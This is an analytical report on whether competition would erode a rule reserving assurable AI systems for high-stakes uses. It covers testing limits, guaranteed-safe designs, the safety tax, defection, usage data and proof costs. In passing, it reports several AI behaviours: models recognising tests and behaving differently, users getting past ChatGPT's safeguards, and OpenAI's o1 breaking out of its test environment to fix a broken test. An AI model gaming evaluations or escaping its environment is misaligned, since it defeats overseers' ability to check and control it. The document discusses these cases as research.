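# Competitive pressure to use frontier AI where the stakes are highest

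## What would it mean to reserve assurable AI for high-stakes uses?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce these models by large-scale training, and nobody, including the companies, fully understands how they work. The models write software, carry out long tasks on their own and advise on nearly any subject, but they also fail in ways nobody predicted. In most work these failures are tolerable, because a person can fix a bad paragraph or a bug afterwards. They are much less tolerable in a high-stakes use, meaning one in which a failure could kill many people, disable essential services or cause irreversible losses. Examples include aiming weapons and running a power grid or a payment system.

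Some researchers want to use ordinary trained models for most work and allow only assurable systems in high-stakes uses. The rule that sets those uses apart is called a safety carve-out. Assurance is evidence and argument, open to outside checking, that a system will stay within a stated limit of risk in a stated use. An assurable system is one designed so that its makers can produce such evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance similarly, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will do what it should without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The scope matters because nobody can assure a system for everything at once.

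The objection to this plan is that competition could undermine it. A stronger system may bring the largest advantage over competitors in high-stakes work. If so, armed forces, banks, infrastructure operators and AI developers would abandon weaker, assurable systems once these put them at a disadvantage.

### Why testing is not enough

The simple alternative is to test a frontier model until there is enough evidence to trust it. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic argument against relying on testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over missions of one to ten hours. Testing a program to show that it meets such a target takes impractically long.

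If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. The shortest such run is T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table with the same figure from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. At 99% confidence, the figure rises to 4.6 billion hours.

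Running many copies of an AI at once could shorten the test. Ten thousand copies would cut 340,000 years to 34, and a million would cut it to about four months, which a large AI company could perhaps arrange. But Daniels and Tudor point out that the test must show no failures, the pattern of use must match real service exactly, and any change to the software generally means starting the test again. Companies often replace or adjust frontier models. Hours spread across many copies are also not equivalent to hours on one. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each in June would not reveal that fault.

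Another reply is to let several systems check one another. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, a majority vote among them goes wrong only about three times in a trillion. But that low rate depends on independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Frontier models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so there is little reason to expect their failures to be more independent.

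The argument is weaker for systems that don't act continuously. For a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli's expected test time drops to 1.3 years. The IEC table requires only 300,000 failure-free trials for a system that acts on demand, if a failure chance of one in 100,000 per demand is good enough. Testing can therefore provide substantial evidence of reliability for rare, separable decisions, provided the trials resemble real use.

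That proviso is hard to meet with trained models. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it, and that hostile users look for inputs that testers missed. Users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although evaluators had examined it for months. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, worked out how long a developer must test before the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding agents, their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. The result is not directly comparable with one in a billion, because it counts sessions rather than hours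 and a new kind of failure is not necessarily a disaster. But Li and colleagues add that sampling, however good the method, cannot bound the expected harm if an event too rare to show up in testing can do unlimited harm.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power get round the limits of testing by also writing a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim ("this control system is acceptably safe") to evidence about the design. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this method depends on precise specifications, components whose behaviour engineers understand, outputs that are the same for the same input, and a configuration that doesn't change after approval. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise lists repeatable behaviour and well-characterised failure modes among the demands of safety-critical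 industries. Frontier models have few of these properties. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and a firm that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

### Systems that outsiders could check

The most ambitious alternative is a "guaranteed safe" design, an idea developed in papers from 2023 and 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues named the approach and defined its three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including the uncertainty in those effects. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation or, weaker still, an estimate of such a bound that improves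 with more computation. For a power grid controller, the world model would consist of the network's equations and ranges for demand and weather, and the specification would set limits on voltage and frequency. The verifier would have to show that no command the controller could issue would push the grid outside those limits.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called for software that comes with a proof of its safety, and hardware that runs only such software. They expected AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as checkable code, so the final system would generally not be a neural network. Their order of priority amounts to an early proposal for treating high-stakes uses separately: nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

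The main weakness of assurable AI is that its mathematics may not match the world. A proof covers only what the world model covers, and someone has to define harm in symbols. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built on language models, found that translations from plain language into formal requirements mostly get the syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. No approach in the survey was at once sound, complete, scalable, tied to real meaning and useful. Only runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it works, had a demonstrated record in production, and its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

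A more modest idea is to use models that a person can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to building opaque models and explaining them afterward. She wanted models whose reasoning is open from the start, and gave examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that practices developed for handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm, do not suit decisions in which even one error may be too many. One of its cautionary examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. "High stakes" in this literature often means something smaller than a power grid failure, since decisions about bail or medical treatment mostly affect one person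 at a time.

The remaining way to make AI assurable is to have the system do less. Engineers can list the hazards of a single-purpose tool, such as one that forecasts electricity demand, and work out from them how dependable it must be, but nobody can do that for a general assistant. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 for meeting the demand for advanced AI with many bounded services instead of one general agent. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.

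Reserving high-stakes uses for assurable AI need not exclude frontier models altogether. Engineers can place an untrusted model behind a simpler, assured guard that blocks dangerous commands. Tegmark and Omohundro would even let an inscrutable system recommend actions, as long as it supplies a proof of safety with each one. A rule of this kind governs which component makes the final decision, and it preserves some of the stronger model's ability, though how much will vary considerably from task to task.

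### The concentrated safety tax

The safety tax is the performance, money or time that an actor gives up by choosing the safer system. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, lets it vary with how capable the technology is, whereas people often picture it as a fixed share of all spending. The best economic case for reserving assurable AI for high-stakes uses lets the tax vary by task. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, responds to the standard complaint that a laboratory with a large safety tax loses to one with none. He argues that this complaint assumes the tax falls equally on every action.

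If high-stakes work makes up a fraction f of an organisation's AI spending, and doing it safely multiplies its cost by m, the total bill becomes 1 + f(m − 1) times what it was. With f at 0.1% and m at 100, the bill rises by about 10%, which many organisations could afford.

The result is sensitive to f. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* opens by referring to less than 1% of tasks. At a full 1%, the same hundredfold cost nearly doubles the bill, and m would have to fall to 11 to hold the rise at 10%. Because f is a share of spending rather than a count of tasks, the bill roughly triples if the critical 0.1% of tasks are long ones that use 2% of the computing.

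Gooen suggests two ways to keep the fraction small. One is to get better at recognising critical tasks, which he says include developing frontier models. The other is to arrange work so that only a small part of it is dangerous, just as a company gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and makes everyone else file a request. He accepts that the plan fails if risk turns out to be spread thinly over everything.

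The multiplier of 100 is illustrative, and the extra money would not buy proof of safety. Gooen mostly has in mind more checking while a model runs, and language models that have been vetted more heavily or tuned for transparency. Such systems may well be safer, but few of them would count as assurable in the sense used here. We therefore can't use the multiplier to estimate what a guaranteed-safe system would cost, or to judge whether one could do the same job however much was spent.

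### The objection at full strength

An actor in a contest has to judge assurable AI by how it performs where rivals compete hardest, rather than by its average overhead. Suppose an air force uses 0.1% of its computing for the software that guides its interceptors, and an assured version needs a hundred times as much. The air force can manage the resulting 10% increase in its total computing. But if the assured software reacts half a second later than the enemy's, and that delay decides the engagement, the air force loses even though the overall increase was small.

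Gooen's arithmetic works because an actor can move money around a budget. A shortfall in ability at the decisive moment can't be offset elsewhere in the same way, and how much it matters depends on what the ability was for. Some value is positional, meaning that it comes from being ahead of a rival. A trading firm that gets to a price second, for example, gains nothing from having been nearly as fast. A hospital's diagnostic system, by contrast, is useful whatever other hospitals use, and a slightly weaker one is only slightly less useful. If high-stakes uses are mostly like the trading firm's, a small gap in performance can deprive an actor of nearly everything it wanted from the system.

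Accidents add to this pressure because much of the damage from a failed weapon or a collapsed payment system falls on people other than the actor who took the risk. That actor therefore has reason to accept more danger than everyone together would. Cheating is also easy because high-stakes uses are concentrated in a small share of operations, which is what made the tax tolerable. An organisation can recover the whole advantage by switching only a thousandth of its operations back to the frontier model. Once one rival does so, the others have less reason to hold out.

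Some advocates of safer systems have themselves raised concerns about competitive pressure. Butler and Finelli ended their paper by complaining that the performance advantages of computers over analog equipment had created an atmosphere in which serious safety concerns did not get adequate attention. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro saw little sign that planned regulation would withstand competitive pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues were more hopeful, arguing that guaranteed-safe systems could plausibly stay competitive with those that lack guarantees.

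The objection could fail for several reasons. A use can be high-stakes without being competitive, as with two neighbouring grid operators, who are not racing each other. The assurable system might be nearly as good as the frontier model at the task. Or the frontier model might be so unreliable that its accidents would hurt its owner more than the competitive advantage would help.

### Open withdrawal, waivers and secret use

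Defection here means using a stronger, unassured system for a purpose the carve-out covers, or leaving the carve-out in order to do so. The most visible form is open withdrawal, in which a government or company announces that it no longer accepts the rule. Rivals learn of it at once and can withdraw too. That prospect may deter parties from leaving first, but it also means a single exit can bring down the whole arrangement.

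A waiver exempts a particular case while leaving the rule in place. For example, an official might sign a one-year exception because the need is urgent and the assured version is late. Even advocates of strict rules allow such exceptions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* advises keeping black-box models out of high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", though the same passage expresses doubt that they ever are. In a contest, every party can claim necessity, and some will be sincere. Enough waivers have the same effect as withdrawing from the rule, but without an announcement that would alert everyone else.

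An analyst can secretly ask a frontier model a question on another machine and enter the answer as her own judgement. Neither the records nor an inspection of the assured system will reveal this. Secret use is also where the line between permitted use and defection is hardest to draw. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a frontier model can write a control program without anyone defecting, provided an independent checker verifies the proof that comes with it. But if the same model picks a target and an officer approves it within seconds, the officer's approval is a formality and the unassured system has made the decision.

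## Are the most valuable uses of AI the high-stakes ones?

The competitive objection assumes that a stronger AI system is most valuable where its failure would do the most damage. Whether that is true depends on what "valuable" means.

"Valuable" could mean total revenue, which is what customers pay for AI in a given line of work. It could also mean marginal value, the extra benefit of using a better model. If V(c) is the benefit a user gets from a system of ability c, and F and A are the abilities of a frontier model and an assurable system, the marginal value is V(F) − V(A). A company that drafts all its letters with AI may pay a lot for the service and still lose almost nothing by moving to a weaker model. A third meaning is positional value, where the benefit also depends on a rival's ability r, so V(c) becomes V(c, r). An air-defence system that could stop last year's missiles is worth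 much less once the attacker's guidance software improves, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

The objection depends on marginal and positional value. Marginal value matters because someone who obeys a carve-out can still use the assurable system, so the temptation to defect is only as large as the frontier system's advantage over it, regardless of how much money the work brings in. Positional value adds to the pressure because one party's defection reduces what the others gain by staying within the carve-out. Companies publish revenue, but it is a poor guide to either kind of value.

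### What customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Coding appears to drive much of it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the biggest catalyst of its growth, and said it passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in February. Anthropic's total annualised revenue had passed $9 billion by January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Claude Code therefore brought in perhaps a quarter of revenue, or less if the total grew quickly between January and February. Customers also write code with Claude through other companies' products, which would raise coding's overall share.

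Pricing weakens the link between revenue and stakes. Of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who pay by usage, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These customers pay about the same for an answer that settles a battle as for a recipe of the same length. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A conversation about a drug interaction therefore brings in very little money, even though bad advice could kill someone.

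Software also dominates the usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 actions that customers' AI agents took through the company's programming interface, and used Claude to classify them. Nearly 50% were software engineering. Finance and accounting made up 4.0%, according to figures that Cosmic, a software vendor, copied from the study. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, coding and the operation of computer systems and agents account for nearly 75% of business customers' messages to agents. That mix may change, because the number of people using OpenAI's coding agent for legal work has grown 108-fold from February 2026, while use among engineers has grown fivefold.

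Few of the actions in Anthropic's sample were plainly high-stakes. Claude classed only 0.8% as irreversible, and the example given is an email to a customer, so irreversible losses on the scale meant here must be rarer still. But high-stakes use could exceed 0.8%, because reversible actions can also cause irreversible harm. A grid operator can reverse a command that cut off a hospital's power, but people may die before the power returns. The researchers also looked at each action in isolation and couldn't tell real operations from tests, and they suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations. If high-stakes work nevertheless made up about 0.8% of an organisation's spending, assuring it at Gooen's hundredfold cost multiplier would raise the total bill by 79%.

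The models people choose when several are available give better evidence of marginal value. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class in the June data, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products. Users seem to value extra ability more for code than for conversation, although default settings and subscription limits also affect the choice. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) describes an experiment in which translators worked with models of different sizes. Stronger models helped them more, and the least skilled gained most. If that pattern held elsewhere, marginal value would be smaller for the experienced specialists who do much high-stakes work, but the experiment covered only short translation tasks.

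### Spending by armed forces, banks and AI developers

Armed forces have been fairly small customers for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million that year, the contract would have made up about 4% of the company's revenue. These contracts don't include the autonomous weapons and other specialised AI that military budgets also pay for.

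Banks buy a lot of AI, though much of it is for office work. OpenAI ranked finance and insurance first among industries for ChatGPT adoption in an earlier 2026 edition of its business data. Writing is the most common business use of ChatGPT, so a bank can have high adoption without using a model in its payment system.

AI developers spend far more. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. That covers serving customers as well as developing models, so it doesn't measure how much AI the company uses in its own research. Internal use is clearly heavy, though. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees.

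### Rating 609 tasks for risk and reward

*Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, by Chawla, Singh and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on this question. It covers the 609 tasks listed for 27 computer occupations in O\*NET, a US database of what people in each job do. Six language models, which the study classes as frontier models, rated every task: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-80B. The prompt told them to compare an expert working with AI to an expert working alone, and to rate risk and reward from 0 to 5. Risk was the added likelihood and severity of harm. Reward was the time or money saved at expert quality, after subtracting the time or money spent checking the AI's work. Chawla and colleagues averaged the six models' ratings, then scored each occupation by weighting its tasks for importance, relevance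 and frequency.

Risk varied more than reward. Average risk ranged from 1.50 for video game designers to 4.16 for information security engineers, while average reward ranged from 2.91 for digital forensic analysts to 4.13 for computer programmers. (The paper's text gives the lowest reward as 2.70, but its table of occupations has 2.91.) Web developers scored 3.94 for reward and 2.55 for risk, whereas information security engineers scored 3.46 for reward, below their risk score of 4.16. When the study extended the ratings to 108 healthcare and legal occupations, risk exceeded reward in 99.

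The counts for individual computer tasks bear most directly on the premise:

| Risk of the task | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward | Share with high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 34 | 39 | 53% |
| Medium | 4 | 224 | 233 | 51% |
| High | 3 | 70 | 1 | 1% |

About half of the low- and medium-risk tasks had a high reward, compared with one of the 74 high-risk tasks. That one was gathering intelligence on vulnerabilities, a task for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. Actual use is consistent with these ratings, since none of the ten computer tasks most common in Claude conversations was high-risk, and eight combined medium risk with high reward. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, likewise argue that forecasts based on what AI can do neglect the liability, compliance and physical safety problems that slow its adoption.

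Six people with relevant expertise each reviewed the models' ratings for 90 of the tasks, and they agreed with 97.2% of the reward ratings and 92.6% of the risk ratings. But they saw the models' average scores and a summary of the reasoning before they judged, and it is easier to accept a plausible number than to come up with a different one. Chawla and colleagues had also tuned the prompt to make the models agree with one another, so the models' agreement is weak evidence that their ratings are right. Even so, the models differed considerably on the level of risk. Qwen3's ratings averaged 2.22 and Gemini's 3.63, a gap nearly as wide as the one between web developers and information security engineers.

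The ranking of occupations deserves more trust than the claim that risk "exceeds" reward in some of them, which also assumes that a point on one scale is equal to a point on the other. The ratings reflect what the models learned about typical work from their training text. Nobody timed the tasks or counted accidents. A separate survey of workers, which covered 144 of the tasks, offers some support for the ratings. Tasks that workers said needed more expertise tended to have a lower net gain in the models' ratings. However, experts' views on how far AI could automate a task did not correlate with that gain.

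The definition of reward limits the study more than the choice of raters does. The study subtracts the effort of checking from reward, so a riskier task tends to get a lower reward partly by definition. It also fixes quality at the expert's level, so the ratings leave out any benefit from doing better than an expert. In security work that may be the main benefit, because finding a flaw before an attacker does matters much more than saving an afternoon's labour. Chawla and colleagues treat skilled attackers as a reason for caution about AI, but those attackers also give a defender a reason to want the strongest model available. The study is therefore decent evidence that high-stakes work does not offer the largest labour savings, but it has little bearing on positional value.

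### Code for a power grid, advice for a commander

Any estimate of the high-stakes share depends on where one draws the line, which is difficult for software. One O\*NET task in the study covers writing and maintaining programs for tracking inventory, storing data or controlling equipment. It was rated high in reward and medium in risk, and it is among the ten most common computer tasks in Claude conversations. The description covers both a program that tracks a shop's stock and one that controls the switches in an electrical substation, and either is easy to undo on the day someone writes it.

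A carve-out that defines high-stakes work by activity would cover hardly any coding, so it would miss a faulty grid controller. Defining such work by where the code is used would cover the controller, but the author of a general-purpose software library may never learn which utilities have installed it. The share of covered work could also grow quickly. If one coding action in fifty contributed to a high-stakes system, those actions alone would make up about 1% of all the actions in Anthropic's sample, more than the share that Claude classed as irreversible.

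A more workable rule would apply at the last point where somebody could catch the fault. A utility would need assurance for the exact version of the code it installs, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This would give the duty to an organisation that a regulator can identify, and leave most coding open to frontier models. However, the utility would have to pay for the checking, which could be very expensive for a large program.

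Advice is harder to classify, because a model that recommends a target or a trade takes no action that could be logged as irreversible. A reasonable test is whether someone would usually act on a bad recommendation. A commander who has an hour to decide, other sources of intelligence and a record of rejecting poor advice provides a real check, unlike an officer who approves a target within seconds.

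The way people supervise an AI system can change even when the system doesn't. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still supervising it, but a classification based on their first week of use would be out of date. In the data from customers' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

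When traders use AI, harm can come from many uses at once. Bad advice to one trader costs one firm money, which would rarely count as high-stakes under the definition used here. But if thousands of traders follow the same model, they might all sell together and bring down a market. That combined effect would meet the definition, even though no single use would.

### Where the premise holds

Measured by revenue, the most valuable uses of AI are not, in general, the high-stakes ones, and the thinner evidence on labour savings also suggests they aren't. However, some high-stakes uses are also contests, and in a close contest a small difference in ability can be worth a great deal. Missile defence and cyber defence are the clearest examples. AI research is another if it counts as high-stakes, as Gooen thinks it should.

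The evidence for this version is mostly reasoning about how contests work and what the competitors believe. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats fast adoption as a military advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. Both organisations have an interest in making these claims, and neither claim measures what the advantage is worth. But an actor that believes it will lose has a reason to defect even if it is mistaken.

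Other high-stakes uses, such as controlling radiation doses in a hospital, involve little or no rivalry. Competition can also be fierce where the stakes are low, as in online advertising. A carve-out that covered every high-stakes use would therefore face strong competitive pressure in only some of them. The strength of that pressure depends on how much worse the assurable system is than the frontier model at the particular task.

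## How much performance does an assurable system give up?

How much performance an assurable system gives up depends mostly on the task. The loss can be close to zero when the system makes predictions from structured records, but it is probably large for open-ended work such as research. Software that has been proven correct can run as fast as software that hasn't, though producing the proof takes extra work, mainly in time and money.

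### Predictions from structured data

In structured data, each column means something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that models of such data don't have to be complicated to be accurate. In her experience, simple models usually predict about as well as neural networks once analysts have prepared the data well.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. She compares it with a machine-learned model that has only three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

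An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by making this sum as small as possible:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The designer therefore decides in advance how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, which is a small-scale version of a safety tax.

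Matching COMPAS is weak evidence that interpretable models can match powerful ones, though. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin thinks it would itself count as interpretable if its owner published it. Her work on New York City's power grid is better evidence. She and her colleagues were predicting failures from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. Because they could read their models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about its origin. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models they ended up with were simple.

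A complicated model may also do worse in use than in a test. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Later comparisons partly support Rudin. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that methods based on decision trees still beat deep learning on medium-sized tables of data. But these methods combine hundreds of trees, so people can't read the resulting model the way they can read three rules. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables that outperformed the tree methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Opaque models may therefore be gaining an advantage even on tables of data, and a small difference in performance could matter to a lender competing for customers.

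*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a rule that Rudin proposed for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Nobody could use an opaque model for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. This carve-out would be unusually stable, because it would ban opaque models only where an interpretable one is nearly as accurate. Rudin also suggests a milder rule requiring sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable ones do, which would at least measure the safety tax for each task.

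Courts kept using COMPAS even though it had no measured advantage. Rudin's explanation is that a company can charge for a secret score but would struggle to charge for three rules that fit on a card. Assurable systems can therefore lose because nobody profits from selling them. A judge who can see the three rules knows why they predict an arrest, but the prediction can still be wrong.

### Images and language

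Frontier models mostly work with text, images and sound, where engineers have already given up components they could inspect for better performance. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes this change in language programs. Before 2018, a language program was usually a chain of modules that split text into sentences, labelled the parts of speech and worked out the grammar. Engineers wrote many of the modules by hand or trained them separately, so they could inspect what each one passed to the next. End-to-end training replaced the chain with a single network that goes from raw input to final output.

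The single network saved a lot of work and, given enough data and computing power, performed better, because training could adjust every layer to improve the final result. However, it was harder to interpret. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. That may well be right for recognising an object in a photograph, but an interpretable system that can write software or plan a research project would be a far greater advance.

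### Do tools lose to agents?

One common proposal for open-ended work is to use AI only as a tool, which answers questions and leaves every action to a person, rather than as an agent, which acts on its own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools at both acting and learning.

The argument about acting starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, improving the AI can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading system in which people account for half the delay can at most double its speed this way. As the AI gets faster, removing the person also produces a larger speedup. If a model and its human reviewer each take one second, removing the reviewer doubles the speed. If a new model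 takes a hundredth of a second and the reviewer still takes one second, removing the reviewer makes the process about 100 times faster.

Human involvement may also stop improving decisions. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

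Gwern argues that agents have an advantage in learning because they can choose what to learn from. An agent can run the most informative experiment, look something up, or spend longer on a hard question. Similarly, clinical trials that adapt to early results can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, and then it is just a tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

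One reply is that most of a system's intelligence can be in a part that isn't an agent. A language model gets much of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and for models of GPT-3.5's generation this training took nearly all the computing. Comparatively little further training then turned the predictor into an assistant. If that pattern held, a developer could keep the large predictor and build something safer on top of it. But AI companies have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven whether or not engineers want this, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

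Much of Gwern's evidence about learning also concerns choices made during training, such as which data to use. An agent could make those choices in a laboratory and produce a tool for everyone else. The laboratory would then have the dangerous system, so this arrangement doesn't help if AI research is itself a high-stakes use.

For high-stakes work, the more important reply is that an assurable system need not be a tool. An aircraft's autopilot acts without human approval, and so do the relays that disconnect a faulty power line. Engineers can assure these systems because they do only a few things, within known limits. Trading programs are also highly autonomous but can take only a narrow range of actions. Gwern's argument about speed is therefore a strong objection to requiring a person to approve everything, but a much weaker one to requiring that the machine be provably safe. An assurable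 system gives up breadth, and how much that matters depends on the task.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

RAND, an American research organisation, has estimated what an economy would lose by restricting AI to tools. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modelled two extremes from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In Agent World, AI workers can do anything a human worker does, and their number grows with investment in computing. Output Y in each world is:

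- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

K is the stock of capital, A the level of technology, L the number of human workers and N the number of AI workers. Sytsma sets capital's share of output, α, at 0.35 and varies the number of people one AI worker is worth, ω, from 1 to 10. In the model, technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools raise a human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, while AI agents join the research workforce.

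Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% with no AI. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates of 2.0% and 4.6%, the ratio would be only about 1.65.

The results depend most on how many AI workers a unit of computing can support, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold and classes as highly speculative. The share of output that goes into computing and the productivity of AI researchers also matter a great deal. In about 2% of runs, where agents were inefficient and computing was scarce, Tool World did slightly better. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce gained little, while those above 90% pulled ahead rapidly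 towards the end of the period.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since Sytsma assumes that the number of human workers limits Tool World but not Agent World. Sytsma also assumes that Agent World's makers have solved the safety problems that a carve-out exists to deal with. And the model keeps agents out of the whole economy, whereas a carve-out would keep only unassured agents out of a small part of it. For most carve-outs, then, 3.8 percentage points a year is far too high an estimate of the lost growth. The exception would be a carve-out that covered research in general, because the model's agents speed up growth most through research.

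Even a loss this large could be worth accepting. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill a large share of the population would easily be worth more than that. But the model describes a single planner with no rival countries, so it leaves out the pressure on a government that fears falling behind.

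### The price of a proof

The standard example of proven software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods.

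seL4 ran about as fast as comparable kernels that had no proof. But the team had to keep the kernel small and write it in a style that suited proof, and they assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, even if the effort grew no faster than the code. The need for proof therefore used to limit mainly the size of software, because a team had the resources to prove the kernel but not the applications that run on it.

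Some proofs already took little human effort. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that Amazon runs an automatic solver a billion times a day as part of the security controls on its storage service. Nobody has to write those proofs, because the questions fit a very simple logical language. General-purpose proof assistants such as Lean can express almost any mathematics, but until recently a skilled person had to spell out each step.

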